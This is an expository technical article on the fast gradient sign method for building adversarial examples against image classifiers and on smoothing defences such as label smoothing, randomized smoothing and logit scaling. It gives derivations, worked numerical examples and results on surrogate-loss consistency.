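# The Fast Gradient Sign Method and Smoothed Classifiers as a Preemptive Defence Against It

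## How the fast gradient sign method works, and what smoothing a classifier means

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an input, usually an image, so that a machine-learning classifier puts it in the wrong class. It changes every number in the input by the same small amount, each in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method as a way to produce such inputs fast enough to train on them. Researchers still use it as a baseline that needs little computation. For example, *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) uses it alongside projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger reference attack that takes many small gradient-sign steps within the same limit on the change.

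A classifier's operator can also prepare for FGSM before any attack arrives. One group of these preemptive defences is called smoothing. The term covers several quite different measures, and an argument for one seldom applies to the others. Distinguishing them requires a clear understanding of the attack.

### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that neural networks with excellent test scores fail on such inputs, and that an example built against one network often causes errors in another. Their method solved a constrained optimisation problem for each example, which made it too slow to repeat throughout training.

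"Slightly" needs a number. Write the input as a list x of n features (for an image, the pixel intensities, scaled to run from 0 to 1) and the altered input as x'. The budget ε is the largest change that the attacker may make to any single feature:

|x'ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i.

Mathematicians call this a bound in the max norm, or L∞ norm. It doesn't limit how many features can change, and FGSM changes nearly all of them.

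Goodfellow and colleagues justified this measure by the limited precision of sensors. A digital image with 8 bits per pixel discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller changes. Budgets in experiments are usually larger. *Auto-ART* (2026) records 8/255 (about 0.03) as the standard for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed 0.25, reasoning that each pixel amounts to ink or no ink and that people can still read the altered digits. Units differ between papers. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives ε in raw pixel values from 0 to 255, so an ε of 8 there is the same as 8/255 in other papers.

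FGSM is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker has the classifier's structure and weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can see at most the classifier's answers, and often builds the adversarial example against a substitute model in the hope that it will also fool the target. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that the black-box setting is more realistic, since outsiders rarely have the weights, but still want white-box tests because these measure the worst case.

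The worst case for a defended classifier includes an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence and can succeed where plain FGSM fails. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under a given attack and budget, and it means very little unless both are stated.

### Logits, probabilities and the loss

A hard classifier returns only a class. A soft classifier returns a probability for each class. Most neural networks can serve as either, because they compute a raw score for every class, the logit, and both kinds of answer follow from the logits. For the hard answer one takes the class with the largest logit (the argmax). For the soft answer one applies the softmax function, which turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of K classes into probabilities:

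pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

Logits of 2, 0 and −1, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. If the class with logit 2 is the true one, the margin is 2 − 0 = 2. A negative margin means that the classifier has misclassified the input.

An attacker who wants to use gradients cannot do much with the hard answer. It jumps at the boundary between two classes and stays flat everywhere else, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction to move in. The same problem arises in training, where the quantity of real interest is the count of errors. The remedy in both cases is a smooth surrogate, a differentiable function in place of the step. Softmax stands in for the argmax, and cross-entropy stands in for the count of errors. For an input x with true class y, cross-entropy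 is

L(x, y) = −log p_y,

the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. In the example just given it is 0.17. With two classes it depends on the margin m alone, as log(1 + e^(−m)), which falls steadily as m grows and never quite reaches zero.

The attack raises the loss as a surrogate for causing a wrong answer, but Wiyatno and colleagues acknowledge that a higher loss does not guarantee one. They defend the approach by noting that a misclassified input has a larger loss than it would if it were classified correctly. This always holds for two classes but can fail for three. For example, an input is classified correctly if its true class has probability 0.40 and the other two have 0.30 each, which gives a loss of 0.92. If the true class instead has probability 0.45 and another class has 0.55, the input is misclassified, yet the loss is only 0.80. Such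 cases matter little when the attack greatly lowers the true class's probability, but they matter more near the decision boundary.

### The attack step by step

The formula for FGSM is

x' = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list with one entry per feature. To carry it out, the attacker does the following.

1. Run x through the classifier and read off the logits and probabilities (the forward pass).
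2. Compute the loss L(x, y) from the probability of the true class.
3. Work backwards through the network to obtain ∇ₓL. Entry i gives the rate at which the loss rises when feature i rises.
4. Keep only the sign of each entry: +1, −1, or 0 where the entry is exactly zero.
5. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to x.
6. Clip the result to the valid range, so that no pixel drops below 0 or exceeds 1.

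Step 3 uses backpropagation, as training does, but FGSM changes the input to raise the loss instead of changing the weights to lower it. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes that this takes computation comparable to one forward and one backward pass, which explains much of why test suites have included the method for so long. If a background pixel is already at 0 and the formula would lower it, clipping keeps it at 0, and the attacker's budget for that pixel goes unused.

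Step 4 discards the information about which features matter most, but under a linear approximation of the loss, no other change within the budget raises the loss more. This is because the budget limits each feature separately. Moving a feature with a tiny gradient entry doesn't reduce how far the others can move, so the attacker may as well move every feature the whole way. The method does not look for the smallest change that works. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that it was designed for speed, not for closeness to the original image. A larger ε makes an error more likely but also makes the tampering easier for a person to notice, as Papernot, Faghri and colleagues explain in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2018), the manual of a software package of reference attacks.

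A targeted version aims at a particular wrong class t. The attacker computes the loss as though t were the correct answer and moves downhill on it:

x' = x − ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, t)).

The sign flips because a low loss for t means a high probability for t. Kurakin and colleagues targeted either a random class or the class with the lowest predicted probability. They used the least likely class because ImageNet, a large photo collection with many classes, includes very similar ones, such as Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes. An untargeted attack may only swap one for the other, which is easy and fairly harmless.

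Kurakin and colleagues found another reason to keep the true label out of the formula while studying adversarial training, in which a network trains on adversarial examples generated afresh as training proceeds. A network they trained on FGSM examples classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. They attributed this to the perturbation, which is so simple and regular that the network could learn to identify the label from it. The effect disappeared with attacks that do not take the true label as an input, and they recommended using the network's predicted class instead. High accuracy on FGSM examples after FGSM training is still somewhat suspect.

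Another variant limits the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of the change to each feature. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, call it the fast gradient method:

x' = x + r·∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₂.

Here ‖·‖₂ is Euclidean length (the L2 norm) and r is the length of the step, which most papers also call ε. This version keeps the gradient's proportions. Suppose an input has three features and the gradient is (0.3, −0.4, 0). FGSM adds (ε, −ε, 0), whereas the L2 variant adds (0.6r, −0.8r, 0), which changes the second feature more because it has a stronger effect on the loss. The limits ε and r are on different scales. An FGSM step that moves all n features has Euclidean length ε√n, so an ε of 0.25 on 100 features corresponds to a length of 2.5.

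### A classifier with 100 features under attack

A logistic classifier is one of the simplest soft classifiers. It has two classes and one logit, z = w·x + b, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. It gives the positive class the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For example, suppose a logistic classifier has 100 features, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and an input from the positive class has a logit of 2. The classifier correctly favours the positive class, with a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. We assume that no feature is close enough to its limits for clipping to matter.

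The gradient of the loss with respect to feature i is −(1 − 0.88)·wᵢ, so every entry is about 0.012 in size and has the opposite sign to its weight. FGSM with ε = 0.25 therefore lowers each feature with a positive weight by 0.25 and raises each feature with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change reduces the logit by 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, so all 100 together reduce it by 2.5, from 2 to −0.5. The probability of the true class falls from 0.88 to 0.38, and the classifier now misclassifies the input. An ε of 0.2 would have moved the input exactly to the decision boundary.

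Random tampering of the same size usually has a much smaller effect. If a coin toss decides whether each feature goes up or down by 0.25, the contributions of ±0.025 mostly cancel. The expected shift is zero and the standard deviation is 0.025 × √100 = 0.25, a tenth of the shift FGSM achieves. To push this input over the boundary, more than 90 of the 100 features would have to move in the direction the attacker would have chosen, which has a probability below 2 in 10¹⁸. Robustness to random noise is therefore poor evidence of robustness to an attack, even when the noise moves every feature by as much as the attacker does.

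The gap between the attack's effect on the logit and that of random signs widens with the number of features. Goodfellow and colleagues give the attack's shift as εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of features, while the random shift grows only with √n. For a 784-pixel MNIST image and weights of equal size, the attack moves the logit 28 times as far as one standard deviation of the random shift. The core of their explanation of adversarial examples is that many tiny changes add up to a large one in high dimensions, and a linear model has no protection against this.

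FGSM is also exact for logistic regression. The gradient has the same signs everywhere, so no other change within the budget does more harm, and taking more steps does not strengthen the attack. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) confirms this on a logistic regression model, measured by AUC (the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one). AUC fell from 0.9040 without an attack to 0.8643 at a budget of 0.1 and 0.7580 at 0.3, and the results for FGSM and PGD were the same to four decimal places.

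Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that common ones behave linearly enough for a linear attack such as FGSM to work, because their designers choose near-linear components to make training easy. To check this, they moved one digit image along the FGSM direction and plotted the ten logits against ε. The curves were conspicuously piecewise linear. Dong and colleagues caution that the assumption may not hold when the change is large. FGSM cannot correct for this because it computes the gradient only once, at the original input. Khan and colleagues treat FGSM as a lower bound on attack strength, since a model that fails against it is not robust in any meaningful sense, but one that withstands it may still fail against a stronger attack.

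### What people mean by smoothing

The word "smooth" has two senses here. In mathematics, a smooth function has no jumps or corners, so its derivatives exist. In writing on defences, a smooth classifier is one whose output changes little when its input changes little, and Papernot and colleagues describe the general intuition behind defences as making the model smoother in this sense. The logistic classifier with 100 features is perfectly smooth in the mathematical sense, but FGSM still fools it because it is too steep. Steepness is usually measured by the Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. For the logit in the example, this is 10 (the sum of the absolute weights) when the input change is measured in the max norm. Khan and colleagues note that lowering this value too far is a problem, because the flattest classifier is a constant function,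 which is useless for prediction.

Four specific techniques share the label.

An ordinary, or hard, label gives the true class probability 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing replaces it with a soft label, which gives the true class somewhat less and shares the rest among the other classes. With ten classes, the target might be 0.9 for the true class and about 0.011 for each of the others. Cross-entropy becomes −Σ qₖ log pₖ, where qₖ is the target for class k. With a hard label this loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but with the soft label above it starts to rise again once the true class's probability passes 0.9, so training no longer favours ever larger margins. Label smoothing was not originally a defence. Kurakin and colleagues list it with dropout and weight decay as a regulariser that the Inception v3 image network uses by default. Defensive distillation, a related method,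 uses another network's output probabilities as the soft targets. Both methods leave the form of the model unchanged, so an attacker can still apply the FGSM formula to it.

Averaging over noise leaves the labels alone and changes how the classifier answers. Randomized smoothing takes a base classifier f, adds random noise to the input many times, and returns the class that f returns most often:

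g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + δ) = c) is largest,

where δ is usually Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ in every feature. The result g is the smoothed classifier. *Auto-ART* credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing the method as a source of certified robustness, that is, of a certified radius around an input within which the prediction provably does not change, measured in Euclidean distance.

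Voting over noisy copies of an input x does not make a linear classifier more accurate. The noise scatters the copies evenly around x, so most of them fall on the same side of the boundary as x. In the example, with σ = 0.25, the logit of the attacked input scatters around −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and about 98% of the noisy copies vote for the wrong class. Any change the vote makes to a deep network's answers comes from bends in the network's boundary.

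Adding noise only during training is a different defence, and Goodfellow and colleagues considered it a weak one. Zero-mean noise has an expected effect of zero on any weighted sum of the features, so most noisy training examples are no harder to classify than the clean ones.

Smooth activation functions change the network itself. An activation function is the simple nonlinear function that a network applies to the output of each unit. The most common one, ReLU, returns u when u is positive and 0 otherwise, with a corner at zero. Softplus, GELU and Swish round off the corner. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, work with adjustable versions, among them the softplus

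(1/α)·log(1 + e^(αu)),

whose second derivative peaks at u = 0 with the value α/4. A small α gives a gentle bend, and a large one gives something close to ReLU. They trained networks adversarially with bends of many sharpnesses and measured robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Accuracy was best when the peak of the second derivative lay between about 4 and 10, and it dropped on both sides, so the gentlest bends were not the most robust. They ran each setting once, which leaves the edges of that range uncertain. And since every network had adversarial training, the result says how to tune such a network and leaves open what a smooth activation would do unaided.

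Filtering alters the input before the classifier receives it. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) reduce the bit depth of MNIST images by rounding every pixel to one of 16 levels. They present this more as an illustration than as serious protection. With evenly spaced levels, a pixel that an attacker raises from 0.40 to 0.42 rounds back to 0.40, which removes the change. If the attacker raises it to 0.55 instead, it rounds to 0.53 and most of the change survives. Other filters blur the image or reconstruct it with less variation between neighbouring pixels.

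Rounding also affects the attack because it is a step function, flat between its jumps. An attacker who differentiates straight through it gets a gradient of zero, so FGSM returns the original image. Making gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples is called gradient masking, and testing with plain FGSM does not distinguish it from robustness.

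## What theory says about replacing the attack with soft labels

Adversarial training is slow because every step needs fresh adversarial examples. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) estimates that with a strong many-step attack it can take 10 to 100 times as long as ordinary training. Label smoothing changes only the training targets and adds almost no computation. If a soft label changed the loss roughly as an FGSM step does, a defender could train on soft labels without running the attack. For a linear classifier with two classes, we can check this with algebra. For deep networks, the theory is less complete, but the case for replacing the attack with soft labels is stronger.

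### The largest increase within the budget

Write g for the gradient ∇ₓL(x, y) and δ for the attacker's change to the input. For small changes the loss is nearly linear in δ:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σ gᵢδᵢ,

where the sum runs over all d features (the previous section called their number n). Since the budget limits each feature separately, the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the sign of gᵢ and the full size ε, and its value is then ε|gᵢ|. The largest possible increase is therefore

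ε·Σ|gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values. The change that achieves it is δ = ε·sign(g), which is the FGSM step. For the gradient (0.3, −0.4, 0) the increase is 0.7ε.

The same reasoning works for other budgets. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, give the general rule that if the budget limits the Lp norm of δ, the largest increase is ε times the Lq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The Lq norm is called the dual of the Lp norm. The L1 norm is the dual of the max norm, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. Since the L1 norm of a vector is never smaller than its Euclidean norm, Helland and VanHoudnos conclude that training against a max-norm attacker smooths a classifier the most. That holds only if both attackers have the same ε. If the Euclidean attacker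 can move as far as the max-norm attacker, a distance of ε√d, the order reverses, because ‖g‖₁ is at most √d times ‖g‖₂.

The linear approximation has an error, and its size depends on how fast the gradient changes. Suppose the gradient changes by at most β for each unit of Euclidean distance. The error is then at most half of β times the squared length of δ. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, state this for a Euclidean budget, where it comes to ½βε². A max-norm budget allows a length of ε√d, so the bound becomes

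½βε²d.

The losses after FGSM and after the best possible attack each differ from the linear estimate by at most βε²d/2, so FGSM falls short of the best attack by at most βε²d.

The factor d makes the bound much larger. For CIFAR-10 images, d is 3,072, and at a budget of 8/255 the bound is about 1.5β. For MNIST images, d is only 784, but researchers often use a budget of 0.3, which gives a bound of about 35β. A linear argument is therefore much safer for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST, unless the MNIST network is far less curved. A ReLU network has no finite β because its gradient jumps at the corners, so the bound applies only to steps that don't cross a corner.

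### Training on the attack as a penalty on the gradient

FGSM training minimises the loss at x + ε·sign(g) instead of the loss at x. To first order, that means minimising

L(x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₁,

which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the L1 norm of its gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of clean and attacked loss, which halves the penalty. Helland and VanHoudnos describe the ordinary loss as the part that orients the decision boundary and the penalty as the part that smooths the surface around it. With cross-entropy the penalty equals (ε/p_y)‖∇ₓp_y‖₁, so for a given slope of the probability it weighs most on inputs whose true class has a low probability. (Gong and colleagues print the factor as p_y where the chain rule gives 1/p_y. The slip does no harm in the case they go on to use, where p_y is close to 1.)

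Goodfellow and colleagues worried that because the sign function has a derivative of zero, gradient descent on the FGSM objective cannot account for how the attack will change when the weights change. To first order, this omission does not affect the gradient. The derivative of ‖g‖₁ with respect to a weight is the sum of sign(gᵢ) times the derivative of gᵢ, which is exactly what training computes when it holds the attack's signs fixed.

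An L1 penalty tends to push small entries to zero, so the theory predicts that training on max-norm attacks gives networks whose gradient is concentrated on a few pixels. Gong and colleagues used the relation in reverse to get cleaner saliency maps, which are pictures of the input gradient that people use to explain a classifier's decision. They chose a penalty that would give the gradient the structure they wanted, then derived the kind of perturbation to train on.

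### The attacked loss and the soft-label loss for logistic regression

Logistic regression needs no approximation. Give the true class the label y = +1 or −1, so that the margin is m = y(w·x + b). With the softplus function ζ(z) = log(1 + e^z), the clean loss is ζ(−m). FGSM lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁, so the loss after the attack is

ζ(−m + ε‖w‖₁).

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this formula, but their printed version also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which would make the attack help the classifier whenever y = −1.

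They contrasted the result with L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss. In the attacked loss, ε‖w‖₁ is inside the softplus, where a large margin can cancel it. When ε‖w‖₁ is 2.5, for example, the derivative of the attacked loss with respect to ‖w‖₁ is 0.62ε on an input with margin 2 and only 0.0006ε on one with margin 10. The derivative of the weight-decay term is the same at every margin. In their MNIST experiments, adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25, whereas even a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was too large and left the network with over 5% error on its training set.

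Zuo (2018), in *Regularization Effect of Fast Gradient Sign Method and its Generalization*, compared FGSM training with the LASSO (regression with an L1 penalty on the weights). He found that FGSM training automatically scales its penalty to the noise in the data, because the gradient of each example is proportional to the model's error on it. It also adds a bias unless the signs of the errors balance in a certain way, a condition he calls sign neutrality. If the budget shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, the estimated weights still approach the true ones at the usual rate. His theorem doesn't cover a fixed budget, which is what a defender has to plan for.

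Now replace the attack with a soft label that gives the wrong class a weight α and the true class 1 − α. The loss becomes (1 − α)ζ(−m) + αζ(m), and since ζ(m) = ζ(−m) + m, this simplifies to

ζ(−m) + αm.

This result is the two-class case of a theorem in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert and Dohmatob, 2019). According to the theorem, training on soft labels is the same as training on hard labels with an added penalty on gaps between logits.

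The attack and the soft label both add something to ζ(−m), so they are easy to compare. The 100-feature classifier from the previous section has ε‖w‖₁ = 2.5 at a budget of 0.25, and its example input had a margin of 2. The table also includes one input the classifier gets wrong and one it gets right with a wide margin.

| Margin m | Clean loss | Loss after FGSM | First-order estimate | Soft-label loss, α = 0.1 | α that would match the attack |
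|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.313 | 3.530 | 3.141 | 1.213 | none |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.974 | 0.425 | 0.327 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.079 | 0.023 | 0.507 | 0.014 |

At a margin of 2, the soft label with α = 0.1 raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.327, while the attack raises it to 0.974. The first-order estimate of the loss under attack, 0.425, is also much too low because the softplus curves upwards between −2 and 0.5. Its error of 0.55 is within the bound ½βε²d, which is 0.78 here since β is at most 0.25.

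A larger α would close the gap at this margin, but no single value works for all inputs. Matching the attack takes α = 0.42 at a margin of 2, which splits the label almost evenly between the two classes, and α = 0.014 at a margin of 5. The attack's effect on the loss shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, while the soft label's effect grows in proportion to the margin. At a margin of 5, the soft label with α = 0.1 adds seven times as much to the loss as the attack does.

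At negative margins the soft label lowers the loss, so only a negative α could match the attack. Goibert and Dohmatob write that smoothing also increases the penalty on very badly classified points, but their theorem implies that it reduces this penalty for two classes and ordinary soft labels.

### What soft labels do to the weights

A mismatch in the loss matters mainly if the two losses lead to different classifiers. Goibert and Dohmatob analyse a model in which one can check whether they do. The two classes are equally common, and feature j has a Gaussian distribution with mean μⱼ in the positive class, mean −μⱼ in the negative class, and variance σⱼ² in both. The Bayes classifier, which is the most accurate one on clean inputs, gives feature j a weight proportional to μⱼ/σⱼ². The most robust linear classifier uses the same formula with every mean shrunk towards zero by ε, and it drops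 any feature whose mean is smaller than ε.

Suppose the data have one strong feature with mean 1 and 100 weak ones with mean 0.1, all with variance 1, and the attack can change each feature by up to 0.2. The Bayes classifier uses every feature and reaches 92% accuracy on clean inputs, but only 44% under attack. The most robust linear classifier uses only the strong feature and reaches 84% on clean inputs and 79% under attack.

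With unlimited data, training on soft labels gives the Bayes weights, up to a common factor. Averaged over Gaussian data, the soft-label loss depends on the weights only through the mean and variance of the margin. The loss is convex in the margin, so for a given mean it is lowest when the variance is smallest. The weights that achieve this are proportional to μⱼ/σⱼ² for any α below ½, and α affects only their overall size. The attacked loss also contains ‖w‖₁, which is large when a classifier relies on many weak features, and this term changes the direction of the weights.

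Goibert and Dohmatob nevertheless report that adversarial label smoothing, a variant that moves the weight α to the class with the lowest logit, beat the Bayes classifier under attack in this kind of model, with 10 features and with 100. Its loss is also convex in the margin, so the exact minimum of the expected loss cannot explain the gain. Unfinished training could explain it, because gradient descent from zero first moves the weights in proportion to μⱼ, which favours features with large means, and stopping early would keep some of that effect.

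### The argument from logit gaps and gradient gaps

A linear classifier is an unfavourable test for soft labels. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can be constant near its training points and still give different outputs at different points. The serious argument for soft labels is that they might encourage a deep network to become flat around its inputs.

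According to Shafahi and colleagues, David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow were the first to observe, in 2016, that label smoothing makes networks more robust, and they proposed it as a cheap replacement for defensive distillation. Shafahi and colleagues went further and asked whether it could replace adversarial training. Their argument starts from the budget that an attacker needs to push an input from its true class y into another class k. If the logits are linear in the input, a step against the difference of their gradients closes the gap between them at the fastest rate, and the smallest sufficient budget is

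(z_y − z_k) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_k‖₁.

They call the numerator the logit gap and the denominator the gradient gap. A network can become more robust by widening the logit gap, shrinking its gradients, or aligning the gradients of different classes so that no small change to the input raises one logit without raising the other.

They compared the formula's predictions with measured accuracy under attack. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255, the formula predicted 55% and the measured accuracy was 56%. For an adversarially trained MNIST network at 0.3, it predicted 57% and the measured accuracy was 95%. They call the formula a good ballpark approximation on MNIST, which seems generous for an error of 38 points. A larger error on MNIST is to be expected, because the factor ε²d in the error bound is larger there.

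Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training shrinks the logit gap but shrinks the gradient gap much more, so the ratio of the logit gap to the gradient gap rises. They explained the smaller logit gap by noting that a network under constant attack makes more errors, and cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident errors. They suspected that the two gaps were linked, and that shrinking the logits directly might also shrink the gradients. Label smoothing shrinks the logits directly. With two classes and α = 0.1, its loss is lowest at a margin of log 9, or about 2.2.

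On MNIST, label smoothing alone reduced both gaps, but the reductions cancelled out and the networks became slightly less robust. When they also added Gaussian noise to the training images, the gradient gap fell sharply and robustness rose. They suggest that the penalty acts only on the training images, whereas adversarial images lie just outside the region those images occupy. Adding noise, they suggest, extends the penalty to where the adversarial images lie.

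A short calculation gives a more specific reason why the combination works. Suppose the network has reached the margin at which the soft-label loss is lowest. Noise with standard deviation σ in each feature makes the margin vary, and to second order this raises the average loss by

½σ²·α(1 − α)·‖∇ₓm‖₂².

The network can reduce this penalty only by making its margin flatter around the input. With a hard label, the factor α(1 − α) becomes p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the true class. The soft-label factor is 0.09 for α = 0.1, while the hard-label factor is 0.0066 at a margin of 5 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10, so the hard-label penalty on a steep margin almost disappears as training continues. The soft label stops the margin from growing, so the penalty on the gradient remains.

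This is the best theoretical argument for soft labels, but it applies only when they are combined with noise and the network is nonlinear. In the Gaussian example above, noise adds the same variance to every feature, so the linear classifier's best weights keep the same direction and accuracy under attack stays at 44%.

### Dividing all the logits by a constant

Softer outputs do not by themselves show that the ratio of the logit gap to the gradient gap has changed. Dividing every logit by a constant T greater than 1 moves the probabilities closer together, which makes the classifier look less confident. But it also shrinks both gaps by the factor T, so their ratio stays the same.

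With two classes, dividing the margin by T has no effect on whether FGSM succeeds. The gradient of the loss points opposite to the gradient of the margin, so the division changes the loss gradient's length but not the signs of its components, and FGSM produces exactly the same image. The margin after the attack is 1/T of what it would have been, so it is negative for exactly the same inputs.

In the example with m = 2 and T = 10, the margin before the attack is 0.2, and the probability of the true class is 0.55 instead of 0.88. After the attack the margin is −0.05 instead of −0.5, so the classifier is still wrong. Someone who looked only at the loss would see a large improvement, because the attack raises it by 0.12 instead of 0.85.

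Multiplying the logits by 10 makes the first-order estimate even more misleading. The margin becomes 20, where the softplus is so flat that the estimated effect of the attack is about 0.00000005, but the actual loss after the attack is 5.0. A small input gradient of the loss is therefore not evidence of robustness unless one also knows the scale of the logits. Low confidence is not evidence of robustness either. Helland and VanHoudnos class defensive distillation as a smoothness regulariser because it softens the outputs, but they note that it is well known to be ineffective against adversarial examples.

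Training with label smoothing can change the direction of the weights as well as their scale. But any part of its effect that only reduces the scale adds no robustness, and comparing confidences or losses cannot separate that part from the rest.

### More than two classes

With more than two classes, dividing the logits still leaves every decision of the classifier unchanged, but it can change the image that FGSM produces. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

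∇ₓL = Σ pₖ(∇ₓzₖ − ∇ₓz_y), summed over the wrong classes k.

Each wrong class contributes its own direction to the attack, weighted by its probability. When the logits are far apart, the most probable wrong class largely determines the result. All wrong classes count about equally when the logits are close together, and this can change the signs of the gradient.

A classifier with one input feature can show this. Suppose the true class's logit is 1 above rival A's and 4 above rival B's. Relative to the true class's logit, raising the feature by one unit raises A's by 10 and lowers B's by 30. A is about 20 times as probable as B, so FGSM raises the feature. At a budget of 0.12, the true class's lead over A falls from 1 to −0.2 and the attack succeeds.

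If the logits are divided by 10, the two rivals have similar probabilities, so B's steeper slope prevails and FGSM lowers the feature. On the original scale, the lead over B falls only from 4 to 0.4 and the lead over A grows, so the attack fails. The classifier is no safer, because the image that fooled it before still does. The attacker only has to multiply the logits by 10 before computing the gradient, or attack the margin directly. The ratio of the gaps is 0.1 for A and 0.13 for B at either scale, so a budget of 0.12 is enough to fool the classifier. A label-smoothed model with ten classes can therefore score better under FGSM for a reason unrelated to robustness.

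The soft-label penalty also has a different form. By Goibert and Dohmatob's theorem, ordinary label smoothing adds α times the gap between the true class's logit and the *average* of the others. For logits of 2, 0 and −1, with the first class correct, that gap is 2.5, whereas the margin, which is the gap to the largest other logit, is 2. The margin determines whether the input is misclassified, and the average can change while the margin stays the same, for instance when the logit of an unlikely class rises.

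Variants of label smoothing penalise other gaps. Adversarial label smoothing penalises the gap to the lowest logit, which is 3 here. Second-best label smoothing gives the weight α to the incorrect class with the highest logit, and so penalises the margin. Another variant distributes the weight using a formula with an adjustable temperature, with adversarial and ordinary label smoothing as its two extremes. All of them penalise logits at the training inputs, and none contains the gradient that appears in the first-order form of FGSM training.

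### Whether a smooth loss leads to few errors under attack

All these methods minimise a smooth surrogate loss instead of the number of errors. Statisticians call a surrogate consistent if every sequence of classifiers that drives the surrogate loss to its minimum also drives the error rate to its minimum. In ordinary two-class classification, a convex loss φ(m) is consistent exactly when it is differentiable with a negative slope at zero. Cross-entropy meets this mild condition.

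Under attack most of these guarantees disappear. Here the surrogate is the largest loss that an attacker can cause within the budget, and the target is the share of inputs that an attacker can push into the wrong class. Meunier and colleagues showed in 2022 that no convex loss is consistent in this setting. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, then found the exact condition, which holds for a budget in any norm. A loss φ that never increases with the margin and approaches zero for large margins is consistent under attack if and only if some margin t satisfies

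½(φ(t) + φ(−t)) < φ(0).

A convex loss cannot satisfy it, because convexity means that the average of two values is never below the value at the midpoint.

Frank and Niles-Weed adapt a short counterexample from Meunier and colleagues. Both classes are spread evenly over the same ball, so the two labels are equally likely at every point, and the attack budget is large enough to move any point of the ball to any other. The best classifier gives the same answer everywhere and is wrong half the time. A second classifier has a score of 1/n at the centre of the ball and −1/n everywhere else. The attacker can move every negative example to the centre and every positive one away from it, so this classifier's error rate under attack is 100% for every n. But its scores approach zero as n grows, so its cross-entropy under attack approaches the minimum, 0.693. At n = 100 it is 0.698.

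The soft-label loss also fails the inequality, because the terms αt and −αt cancel in the average. This loss rises for large margins, so it does not meet the theorem's assumptions, but the same counterexample works when α is below ½.

The losses that satisfy the condition are not convex. One is the ρ-margin loss, which is 1 for negative margins, falls linearly to 0 at margin ρ, and is 0 beyond that. Another is a sigmoid curve shifted to the right. Under these losses a score near zero is never the best choice, so a classifier cannot approach the minimum loss with scores that an attacker can easily flip. For the ρ-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed also prove that the error rate under attack exceeds its minimum by no more than the loss under attack exceeds its own minimum. However, both losses are flat or nearly flat at large negative margins, so gradient descent makes little progress there.

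These results allow the classifier to be any function. Real training searches a limited family of functions, for which the results are less encouraging. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, studied generalized linear models and ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They examined calibration, a condition on individual inputs that is usually a step towards proving consistency. Convex losses are not calibrated for these families, including the attacked convex losses that adversarial training uses. Some other losses are calibrated, but calibration no longer guarantees consistency under attack, and Awasthi and colleagues used this to refute a claim in an earlier paper. They proved consistency for the ρ-margin loss under extra assumptions, chiefly that some classifier in the family attains the minimum of the surrogate.

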